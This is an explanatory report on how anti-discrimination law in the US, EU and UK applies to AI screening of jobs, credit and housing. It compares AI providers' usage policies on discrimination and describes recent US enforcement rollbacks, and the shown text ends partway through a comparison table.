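# Discrimination by protected characteristics in deployed AI systems: provider usage policies and anti-discrimination law

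## What does discrimination mean in law, and where does an AI model enter the decision?

Anti-discrimination law limits the reasons for which an employer, lender, landlord or public body may reject someone. Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote the main statutes between 1964 and 2010, with human decision-makers in mind. Many organisations now use software built on language models for part of these decisions. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing, and software built on them can score a thousand résumés in a few hours. The companies that supply the models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, forbid customers by contract to use them for discrimination, so both the law and the supplier's rules can apply to the same rejection. Both matter most for high-stakes decisions, meaning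 those about a person's job, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care, benefits or legal status.

### Treatment, impact and accommodation

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that a law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Each law has its own list.

Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in EU and UK law, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. An example is a landlord who tells a Black caller that the flat has gone, then shows it to a white caller an hour later. In employment, the main US rule is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which an employer may not refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, a claimant has needed to show only that the trait was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons too.

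Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The protected characteristic need not be a reason for the decision. Suppose a warehouse hires nobody under five foot nine. The rule applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men, so it is unlawful unless the work really needs the height. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, from 2021 to 2025. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she includes arbitrary height and weight limits among the rules that this doctrine has led employers to rethink.

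The EU and UK counterpart is indirect discrimination. Under *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* has nearly the same test, under which the person applying the rule must show it to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

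Disability law may also require an employer to treat a disabled person differently from other people. For example, a deaf applicant can ask for a written interview instead of a telephone one. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, the employer must make a reasonable accommodation for a known limitation unless it can show that this would cause undue hardship to the business. The EU directive imposes the same duty unless it would place a "disproportionate burden" on the employer. The UK duty to make reasonable adjustments also bars the employer from passing the cost on to the disabled person.

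This duty matters for automated systems because they are often sold on treating everyone identically. A timed chat interview that gives every candidate ninety seconds per answer may still break the law for a candidate who types with one hand. The US statute also forbids tests that screen out "an individual with a disability" unless they are job-related, so one person can have a claim without statistics about a group. Before making an offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability, but a chatbot that generates its own follow-up questions about a gap in work history could easily do so.

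### Griggs and the three-step test

The rule on unintended effects comes from a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power had 95 employees there, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four other departments. When it dropped that policy, it began to require a high-school diploma for any transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires outside Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

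In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), 13 of the 14 Black employees at a Duke Power plant challenged job requirements that included a diploma. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to finish school. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held, without dissent, that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" a requirement that shuts out a minority and has no link to the job. The company had almost no evidence of such a link. A vice-president testified that it had expected the requirements to improve the workforce generally, but white employees who had joined before the diploma rule, and had no diploma, still did the work satisfactorily and won promotions.

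None of the evidence of a racial gap came from Duke Power's own applicants. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two, against 6% of Black candidates. That is an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group) of about 0.10. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted later, treats anything under 0.8 as a warning. The Court traced the gap to the inferior education that Black pupils had received in segregated schools. In North Carolina at that time, a diploma was what lawyers and computer scientists call a proxy for race, meaning that it stood in for race.

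Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now goes through three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer manages that, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm to the group, which the employer refuses to adopt.

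Employers often fail at the second step. Burrows describes a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. Many of them had already driven trucks successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job.

The first step looks harder when the practice is AI software. A hiring product may extract text from a résumé, score it, rank the scores and apply a cut-off, and the claimant has to identify which of these causes the gap. Under an exception in the U.S. Code, a court may treat the whole process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A model that turns a résumé into a single number seems a natural candidate for that exception, though this is an inference from wording Congress chose long before such models existed.

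This report calls any measured difference in outcomes between groups, lawful or not, a "disparate effect". Two further provisions of Title VII limit what an employer must or may do about one. Under the first, an imbalance in the workforce does not by itself require an employer to give anyone preference. The second forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. An employer who discovers that its screening model scores Black applicants five points too low therefore cannot add five points to their scores. It has to change the model or stop using it.

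The 1991 text is still law, though the Trump administration has been cutting back federal enforcement of it. The text applies only to employment. The main prohibitions in the US housing and credit statutes have no equivalent passage, and claims about unintended effects in those fields have depended on how courts and agencies interpret more general wording.

### Which law covers which decision

The US has no single equality act. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act, whose text the EEOC publishes, covers even the wording of job advertisements, but the U.S. Code's *Age limits* (2012) restricts its protection to people aged 40 and over. The core of the Fair Housing Act is in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, and a neighbouring section extends the ban on discrimination to home loans and appraisals. The Equal Credit Opportunity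 Act, which opens with the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, covers lending of every kind.

The EU instead has separate directives for different characteristics. Besides the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers race. For sex, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers work, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers goods and services. A directive sets a minimum that each member state must put into its own law, and national law can go further. The UK has nearly all of its discrimination law in one act.

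| Law | Decisions | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Jobs | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (US) | Jobs | Age, from 40 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, employment part (US) | Jobs | Disability |
| Fair Housing Act (US) | Sale and rental of homes, home loans | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, familial status |
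| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Any aspect of credit | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of credit rights |
| Directive 2000/43 (EU) | Jobs, social protection, health care, education, goods and services, housing | Racial or ethnic origin |
| Directive 2000/78 (EU) | Jobs and training | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
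| Directive 2006/54 (EU) | Jobs, pay, occupational pensions | Sex |
| Directive 2004/113 (EU) | Goods and services | Sex |
| Equality Act 2010 (UK) | Work, services, public functions, premises, education, associations | Race, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, being married or in a civil partnership |

The differences in the right-hand column can determine whether someone has a claim. A 28-year-old rejected for a job as too young may have a claim in Britain, where the law covers any age group, but not under the US age statute. A borrower can challenge disability discrimination over a mortgage under the Fair Housing Act, but not over a car loan under the credit act, which does not list disability. UK law treats nationality as part of race, but both EU directives from 2000 exclude it. None of the US statutes in the table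 names sexual orientation, although the Supreme Court held in 2020 that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII.

Using a protected characteristic is not always unlawful. EU and UK law let employers treat people differently by age if they can justify it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender's scoring system consider age if the system is statistically sound and never counts an elderly applicant's age against them. The UK Parliament also passed a provision on discrimination because of two characteristics combined, such as discrimination against someone for being a Black woman, but no government has brought it into force.

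### One job application, from provider to applicant

A hospital might advertise for a billing clerk, receive 600 applications, and screen them with a résumé screener it has bought that runs on a language model. The hiring process would then involve a chain of four parties.

The provider trained the model, first on a huge body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers, and rents out access to it. The vendor is the company that used that access to build the screener. Its engineers wrote standing instructions telling the model to compare each résumé with the job description, score it from 0 to 100, and add two sentences of explanation. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product to decide about people. Its recruiter types in the job description and some preferences, and the vendor's software sends these to the model with the text of each résumé. The model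 returns 600 scores. The recruiter opens the top 40 résumés, and the other 560 applicants get a rejection email.

A rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection email. Title VII does not entitle them to the specific reasons for the decision, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives that right to people who are refused a loan.

A protected characteristic can enter the score at several points, even if nobody states it explicitly. Much of this information is in the résumé. A first name usually signals sex. A full name often signals ethnicity or religion, as does a degree from a historically Black college or volunteer work at a mosque. The graduation year shows age to within a few years, and an eighteen-month gap in employment may mean a baby or a long illness. If the screener also reads a cover letter or runs a chat interview, dialect and grammar carry information about race,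 national origin and sometimes disability.

Discrimination can also enter through the hospital's own instructions. "Leave out anyone over 55" would be disparate treatment, and under the Council of the European Union's 2000 directives an instruction to discriminate is itself discrimination. Employers seldom write that, but they do write "recent graduates preferred" or "no unexplained gaps". These instructions are much closer to Duke Power's diploma rule, because their wording is neutral but their effect depends on who has recent degrees and unbroken careers.

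The last way discrimination can enter the decision is through the model's training, which is also the hardest to inspect. A model trained on decades of human writing learns which kinds of people that writing associates with which kinds of jobs. These associations can shift a score without any rule that an engineer could find and delete. Burrows, who advocates stronger enforcement, argues that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. That description fits how these models work. The two-sentence explanation that accompanies the score is also generated text, and it may not reflect how the model produced the score.

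Deleting the names helps only partly, because the other proxies stay in the file. Those can't all be deleted, because many also give real information about the candidate. Graduation dates show experience, and a long absence from billing work might mean that someone does not know the current software. The law does not ban the use of every fact that correlates with a protected characteristic. When a neutral criterion has an unequal effect, the legal question is whether it measures what the job needs, or, in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

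The legal categories also fit a language model loosely. A score that drops because of a career gap looks like a question of disparate impact, while one that drops because of a name looks like treatment because of race, except that no person chose to do it and perhaps no one knew. The hospital cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened. A paired test can help. The hospital runs the same résumé again with only the name changed and compares the results.

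## What do AI providers' usage policies prohibit?

A usage policy is the set of contractual rules a provider attaches to its models. These rules can apply to the recruiter in the example even if the hospital has never dealt with the provider of the model behind its screener. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, covers anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including developers, customers who get access through a cloud service, and the end users of other companies' software. If the screener ran on Anthropic's Claude model, the vendor, the recruiter, and any applicant who typed answers into a chat interview would all have to follow the policy.

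The large providers mostly agree that a person should check important automated decisions. Only some explicitly forbid discrimination, and few mention unintended effects.

### Anthropic's discrimination clause

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, five weeks after its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced it. Users may not "engage in or promote discriminatory practices or behaviors" on the basis of protected attributes. Anthropic names eight: race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. The clause appears in a section on violence and hateful behaviour, beside bans on supporting terrorism and intimidating people. That placement suggests the clause was aimed more at open hostility than at biased scoring systems, but its wording is broad enough to cover an employer who quietly filters out women.

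The word "including" comes before the eight attributes, so the list is not exhaustive. Age is the most obvious omission; it appears instead in a separate ban on deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, such as predatory lending. A recruiter who told the screener to reject everyone over 55 might therefore argue that the discrimination clause does not cover the instruction, but this would not help much, because Anthropic also forbids customers to use its products to violate any applicable law. Customers are therefore obliged to Anthropic, as well as to the state, to follow the anti-discrimination statutes that apply to them.

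The earlier version of this clause, in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect in June 2024. It banned only promoting discriminatory practices, so the literal text did not cover an employer who discriminated without recommending it to anyone. It listed six traits and left out caste and disability, but the list ended with "any other identifying trait", which would have covered age and many other traits.

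Some of Anthropic's other bans bear on discrimination. Customers may not use its models to sort people by biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. They may not build systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects products that claim to detect enthusiasm in video interviews. Customers also may not rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". The 2024 policy banned such ratings outright.

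### Anthropic's rules for high-risk recommendations

Anthropic allows customers to use its models for most high-stakes decisions, but imposes conditions. Its current policy lists eleven areas where the conditions apply. Three are legal, medical and financial advice to individuals. The other eight mainly concern decisions about a person: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to health care, public benefits, and legal status or disputes.

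The employment entry covers screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, setting shifts and pay, evaluating performance, and disciplining or dismissing workers. The housing entry covers ranking rental applications and starting an eviction. The credit entry includes producing a credit score that a lender will use, even if the model never approves or refuses a loan. Anthropic bans customers outright from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release, so criminal justice is not on the list.

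A customer who uses the model to make a recommendation in one of the eleven areas has two duties. First, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. That person needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one, and remains responsible for the outcome. Second, the customer must clearly tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name Anthropic or Claude.

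In the hospital example, the recruiter probably counts as qualified but never opened the résumés of 560 applicants. Rejecting candidates is on the list, so someone has to review those recommendations meaningfully before the rejection emails go out. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", but glancing down a column of scores doesn't seem to be enough. The emails would also have to mention the AI, but not the score or the reasons for it. Neither the review requirement nor the disclosure requirement makes the hospital compare results between men and women or between ethnic groups.

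The exclusions matter almost as much as the list. The duties do not cover general information, such as an explanation of what a law requires. Nor do they apply to business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, or to carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Two more exclusions could take a hiring product outside the rules altogether:

- Internal summaries and analysis are exempt if they are not themselves the final recommendation. A vendor could have the model condense each résumé into five lines and leave the ranking to the recruiter. If the summaries leave out women's achievements more often than men's, they can still affect who gets an interview.
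- Applying a fixed rule is exempt if the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". Software that rejects everyone without a certain certificate would fit. Duke Power's diploma requirement was also a fixed rule, and it would have fitted too.

Anthropic also waives human review, where the law permits, for four kinds of decision that are "wholly favorable" to the person: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial or conditional approvals do not qualify. The waiver does not cover job offers, loans or tenancies, so a customer must have a person review even an acceptance in those areas.

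The waiver is understandable, since few people need protection from a decision to pay their claim in full, but it can let unequal delays go unnoticed. Suppose a model immediately approves most white claimants' insurance claims but sends most Black claimants' equally good claims to a reviewer. Even if the reviewer pays every claim, Black claimants as a group will have waited longer for their money. Someone looking only at the reviewed claims would not see the difference.

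### How the scope of these rules changed

Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced the high-risk rules on 10 May, and they took effect on 6 June. They initially covered seven categories, including one for employment and housing that expressly mentioned résumé screening. The rules required a qualified professional to review content provided to consumers or the public, and also "decisions made about an individual". The requirement to review decisions would have applied to the hospital's screener whether or not an applicant ever saw its output.

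A year later, the company described the scope differently. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August 2025 and effective from 15 September, stated that the requirements applied when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". This made it unclear whether they covered a résumé screener, because the vendor sells it to the hospital and the recruiter sees the score but the applicant doesn't. The more natural reading is that the requirements don't protect the applicant, though one could argue that a rejection is a consumer-facing result of the score.

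The November 2026 text removed that limit. The requirements now apply to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation", which includes a business that ranks job candidates. For about fourteen months before that, Anthropic's public description of the rules left unclear whether they protected people who were subject to a decision but were not anyone's customers.

Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes, including those to the high-risk requirements, as clarifications of existing rules. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the duties stay the same and only the triggers have become more precise. That is a fair description of the duties, since the 2024 policy already included human review and disclosure. It is harder to accept as a description of who must carry them out, unless Anthropic was already treating job applicants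 as consumers.

The list also went from seven broad categories to eleven named areas and dropped automatically generated media content (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). It now deals almost entirely with advice to individuals and decisions about them, so it looks much more like the fields that anti-discrimination law covers.

### OpenAI's policy without a discrimination clause

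The word "discrimination" does not appear in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026. The policy bans threats, harassment and hate-based violence, but an employer can reject every applicant from one ethnic group without violating any of those bans. Any prohibition on that kind of discrimination would have to come from several broader rules in the policy.

OpenAI's privacy rules bar customers from evaluating or classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". The examples given are profiling, inferring sensitive attributes, and social scoring, which usually means rating people on their general conduct and treating them better or worse for it. A vendor that had the model guess each applicant's ethnicity from their surname would break this rule even if it never used the guess. A vendor that guessed ethnicity to check whether its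 screener treated groups equally would seem to break it too, because the rule has no exception for fairness testing.

OpenAI's usage policy bans evaluating people by "personal traits" but does not define how far the ban extends. Diligence is a personal trait, so read literally, the ban would forbid most résumé screening. OpenAI presumably intends something narrower, because the same policy lets customers automate employment decisions if a person reviews them.

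Customers also may not use OpenAI's services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", to exploit vulnerable people, or to obstruct anyone's schooling or use of critical services. Freedom from discrimination is a human right under the main international treaties, so the human rights rule could cover a landlord who screens out Muslim tenants. The rule could also cover many other things, so it gives customers little help in judging beforehand whether a particular screening criterion is acceptable.

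OpenAI's most concrete rule forbids automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The twelve areas include employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, medical and legal matters, essential government services and migration. OpenAI counts any step as an action if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". Sending the hospital's 560 rejection emails without anyone checking them would almost certainly fall under this rule. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require the reviewer to have particular training or the authority to change the result, nor does it generally require that the person affected be told.

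The reference to actions is new. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, covered "high-stakes decisions" and listed the areas without explaining the term. The newer wording suits software agents, which can send an email or submit a form as well as recommend doing so. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification.

OpenAI's policies used to prohibit discrimination explicitly. The general policies it issued in January 2024 told users not to share output for purposes that included bullying, defamation and discrimination based on protected attributes. A similar list appears in OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), guidelines from July 2025 for a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks. They barred "discrimination based on protected attributes" and, separately, automated decisions about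 credit, jobs, housing and insurance without human involvement. The October 2025 rewrite kept the prohibitions on harassment and defamation but dropped the one on discrimination. OpenAI's changelog describes that rewrite only as a move to one set of policies for all its products.

The omission probably makes little difference where discrimination is already illegal, because OpenAI bans "illicit activities" and tells customers that its rules don't replace legal requirements. But in a country that allows discrimination by sexual orientation, Anthropic's clause still forbids customers to discriminate this way, whereas an OpenAI customer would have to work out whether OpenAI's rules on human rights or profiling applied.

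Much of the language in OpenAI's usage policies resembles the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that prohibits a short list of AI practices across the Union. That list includes social scoring, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and predicting crime from someone's personality alone, and all three also appear in OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* tells customers not to use its services for any practice the Act prohibits and refers them to the usage policies for more detail. The overlap may help explain why the policies are more specific about profiling than about ordinary discrimination by employers and landlords, which the EU left mainly to its older equality directives.

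### Google, Microsoft and the open models

An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, still online in November 2024, had the clearest language about effects. It barred users from generating content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", and singled out impacts related to protected or otherwise sensitive traits. The clause did not depend on intent, so a résumé screener that gave women lower scores for no good reason would have produced such content even if its vendor had not meant to discriminate.

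Google rewrote the policy on 17 December 2024 (Swipe Insight, *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines*, 2024) and removed the clause from the general text. The new version instead requires human supervision of automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk fields. Google's examples are employment, health care, finance, legal matters, housing, insurance and social welfare. The policy also forbids facilitating violations of law and violating other people's rights.

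Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* told users that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. If so, Google may regard the old clause as covered by the new rules on rights and legal violations, but a customer reading only the current text would not find it there. The new rule on automated decisions also applies only without human supervision, while the old clause covered unfair content regardless of supervision. The old wording remains, word for word, in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which governs a set of models Google offers to developers of medical software.

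Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, in a copy from July 2025, bars customers from using its AI services to affect individuals in any way that "law or regulation" prohibits. The rule therefore covers unjustified disparate impact wherever the law prohibits it, although the code does not use the term. If a legislature or court narrows the law, the rule narrows too. The code separately requires "appropriate human oversight" in any application that may have consequential effects on matters such as a person's legal or financial position.

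Some companies publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines under the conditions of a licence. The acceptable use policy for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, bans discrimination in providing employment, credit, housing and other essential goods and services. This ban is organised by type of decision, which makes it closer to the structure of American civil-rights law than anything in the Anthropic or OpenAI policies, but it does not list protected characteristics.

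The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that prohibited any use with the intent or effect of discriminating on legally protected characteristics. The wording came from "responsible AI" licences that researchers had drafted some years earlier, and it is about as close to the legal concept of disparate impact as any provider has come. A month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence that places no restrictions on use. An employer who runs R1 on its own computers to screen résumés therefore breaks no provider rule if it discriminates, though the law still applies in full.

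The table compares these texts. For the two open models it gives the licence at release.

| Provider and text | Explicit ban on discrimination? | Characteristics named | Effects mentioned? | Duties for high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability (open list) | No | Meaningful review by a qualified person; disclosure to the person affected |
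| OpenAI, November 2026 | No | None; bans inferring "sensitive attributes" | No | Human review |
| Google, general policy since December 2024 | No | None | Only the harm to individual rights from unsupervised decisions | Human supervision |
| Microsoft, July 2025 copy | Only through a ban on effects that the law prohibits | None in that rule | Yes, where the law prohibits them | Appropriate human oversight |
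| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Yes, in jobs, credit, housing and essential services | None | No | No general duty of human review |
| DeepSeek, V3, December 2024 | Yes | Those the law protects | Yes | No fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights |

The policy with the strictest wording in the table may not protect people best, because providers differ in their ability to enforce their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI can suspend an account, but DeepSeek cannot cut off a customer who has already downloaded V3.

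### Rules for the model itself

Usage policies bind customers, but Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use those documents in training. If the training works, a model may refuse a discriminatory instruction from a customer who has never read the usage policy.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists protections that Claude should maintain by default, regardless of what the operator (the business that builds on the model) tells it to do. One is that Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal actions against users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics.

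In the hospital's case, however, the user is the recruiter who submits the résumés. Applicants are users only if the product includes a chat interview in which they talk to the model directly. The passages that apply to people who aren't users are more general. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes not harming third parties on a client's behalf, and it lists fairness and equality among the values Claude should weigh when a request might do harm.

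OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI instructs its models not to engage in illegal activity and to apply consistent standards when they discuss different groups of people. The first instruction could justify refusing an order to reject older job applicants. OpenAI wrote the second as guidance on fairness in the model's answers, not for ranking job candidates.

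Both documents are better suited to blatant cases. A model can recognise "leave out anyone over 55" as probably illegal. "No unexplained gaps" is much harder to judge because its legality depends on whether the job justifies it and how it affects the whole applicant pool, and a model that scores one résumé at a time has no information about either. A rule against illegal discrimination can also do little about an association the model learned in training, because there is no instruction to refuse.

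## Does the law still reach discrimination that nobody intended?

When a language model marks down résumés with career gaps or certain names, usually nobody has told it to. Whether a rejected applicant can challenge the result now depends heavily on where they live and who is willing to bring the case. US federal agencies have largely stopped acting against unintended discriminatory effects, though several statutes still let private people sue over them. Some states have written liability for such effects into their own law, while Texas's AI act requires intent. The EU and the UK have left their law on indirect discrimination unchanged, but the EU has postponed the AI rules that would require vendors to look for it.

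### How the US agencies withdrew

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies to drop certain cases and rewrite certain regulations, but a president cannot repeal a statute by order.

The first regulations to be cut were those under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, including most hospitals, universities and state benefit agencies. Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, but regulations from the 1960s also barred funded bodies from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted that passage from its regulations on 10 December 2025. The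 change took effect the same day, and Willett notes in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI* that the department skipped the customary period for public comment. The Department of Commerce (2026) made a matching change in April, the Department of Transportation (2026) in June, and the Department of Education (2026) and the federal health department, HHS, in July.

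Under Title VI, this leaves nobody to bring a claim about effects. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people could not sue under the effects regulations, so only the agencies could enforce them. If a hospital's triage software ranks Black patients as less urgent than equally sick white patients, and nobody intended this, the Black patients still cannot sue under Title VI, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will no longer act on the effect alone. HHS will still weigh statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

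The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between the Justice Department's rule and its July 2025 guidance. In that guidance, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised federally funded bodies to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, because she was worried about criteria chosen to favour minorities. The two positions are consistent if an unequal effect counts only as evidence of motive, which is roughly the administration's current position.

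The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026 to state that the act "does not authorize disparate impact claims". The National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the amendment in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October. They also object to two other changes, according to Rouzer (2026), writing on behalf of their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. That ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods in their marketing. The other restricts loan programmes designed for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

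The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has some authority over car loans, went further in August 2026. Its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to stop bringing any disparate-impact claims and dropped the compliance obligations in three settlements with car dealers. They justify the new policy in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, concluding that Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair practices, creates no discrimination claim and that the credit act covers only intentional discrimination. A footnote adds that the statement binds neither the FTC nor the public and leaves state law unchanged.

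### Employment, where Congress wrote the rule down

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can remove it. The administration has reinterpreted it instead. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether those provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The office advises the executive branch, and agencies normally treat its opinions as binding. Its June opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that the provisions were unconstitutional as applied.

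The office keeps all three steps of the claim but makes each harder for the claimant. First, a rejected applicant must prove that the particular practice, rather than outside factors or another practice, caused the gap. The employer then needs to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The claimant can answer with a less discriminatory alternative, but must prove that it would work equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

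That is close to a complete defence for the hospital's résumé screener. A product that compares résumés with a job description has an obvious connection to hiring, whether or not its scores predict who will make a good billing clerk. The office presumes that common requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation are job-related. But the Supreme Court struck down a high-school graduation requirement in *Griggs*. To reconcile its presumption with that ruling, the office argues that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests pointed to a serious risk of hidden intent. The suspicion is reasonable, but the Court didn't rely on it.

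The office also declared parts of the EEOC's guidance unlawful, especially the requirement for validation studies in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, require an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact to produce evidence that the process predicts or measures job performance. The office counts 34 essential documentation items for one type of validation study, 25 for another and 19 for a third, and argues that ordinary employers cannot cope with them. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review in October 2026.

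Under the guidelines, employers should also keep records of how each selection procedure affects applicants by race, sex and ethnic group. If the guidelines are withdrawn, an employer that has bought an AI screener loses a reason to ask the vendor for proof that the screener works and to keep the figures that a claimant would later need.

The EEOC has already given up one of its own sources of data. Since 1966 it had required companies with at least 100 employees to file a yearly form, the EEO-1, giving the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories. The form usually covered 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement. It argued that it did not need the data to enforce the law and that collecting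 it might promote discrimination, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to make the change final.

Lucas contends that companies used the figures to justify hiring by race and sex, and that the EEOC can still subpoena data when it investigates. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, replies that investigators could quickly see from the forms which employers to look at. The data also served more than minority workers. Kalpana Kotagal, the one Democratic commissioner, cited an inquiry into a California supermarket chain suspected of shutting out non-Hispanic applicants. The chain's EEO-1 data had shown an almost entirely Hispanic workforce.

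For AI hiring tools, the loss is smaller than argued, because the form counted employees and screening tools act on applicants. A company could reject women at twice the rate of men and still report a balanced workforce if enough women applied. The applicant records under the 1978 guidelines are much closer to the evidence a claimant would need.

### What people can still sue over

None of this removes private claims created by statute. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, stresses that the opinion neither changes Title VII nor ends private suits. The law firm AGG advises employers to keep documenting the business necessity of their screening practices. Courts may find the opinion persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

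The position differs by field:

| Field | Can a private person sue over unintended effects? | What federal agencies now do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, under the text of Title VII | EEOC has stopped pursuing such claims; the Justice Department reads the text narrowly |
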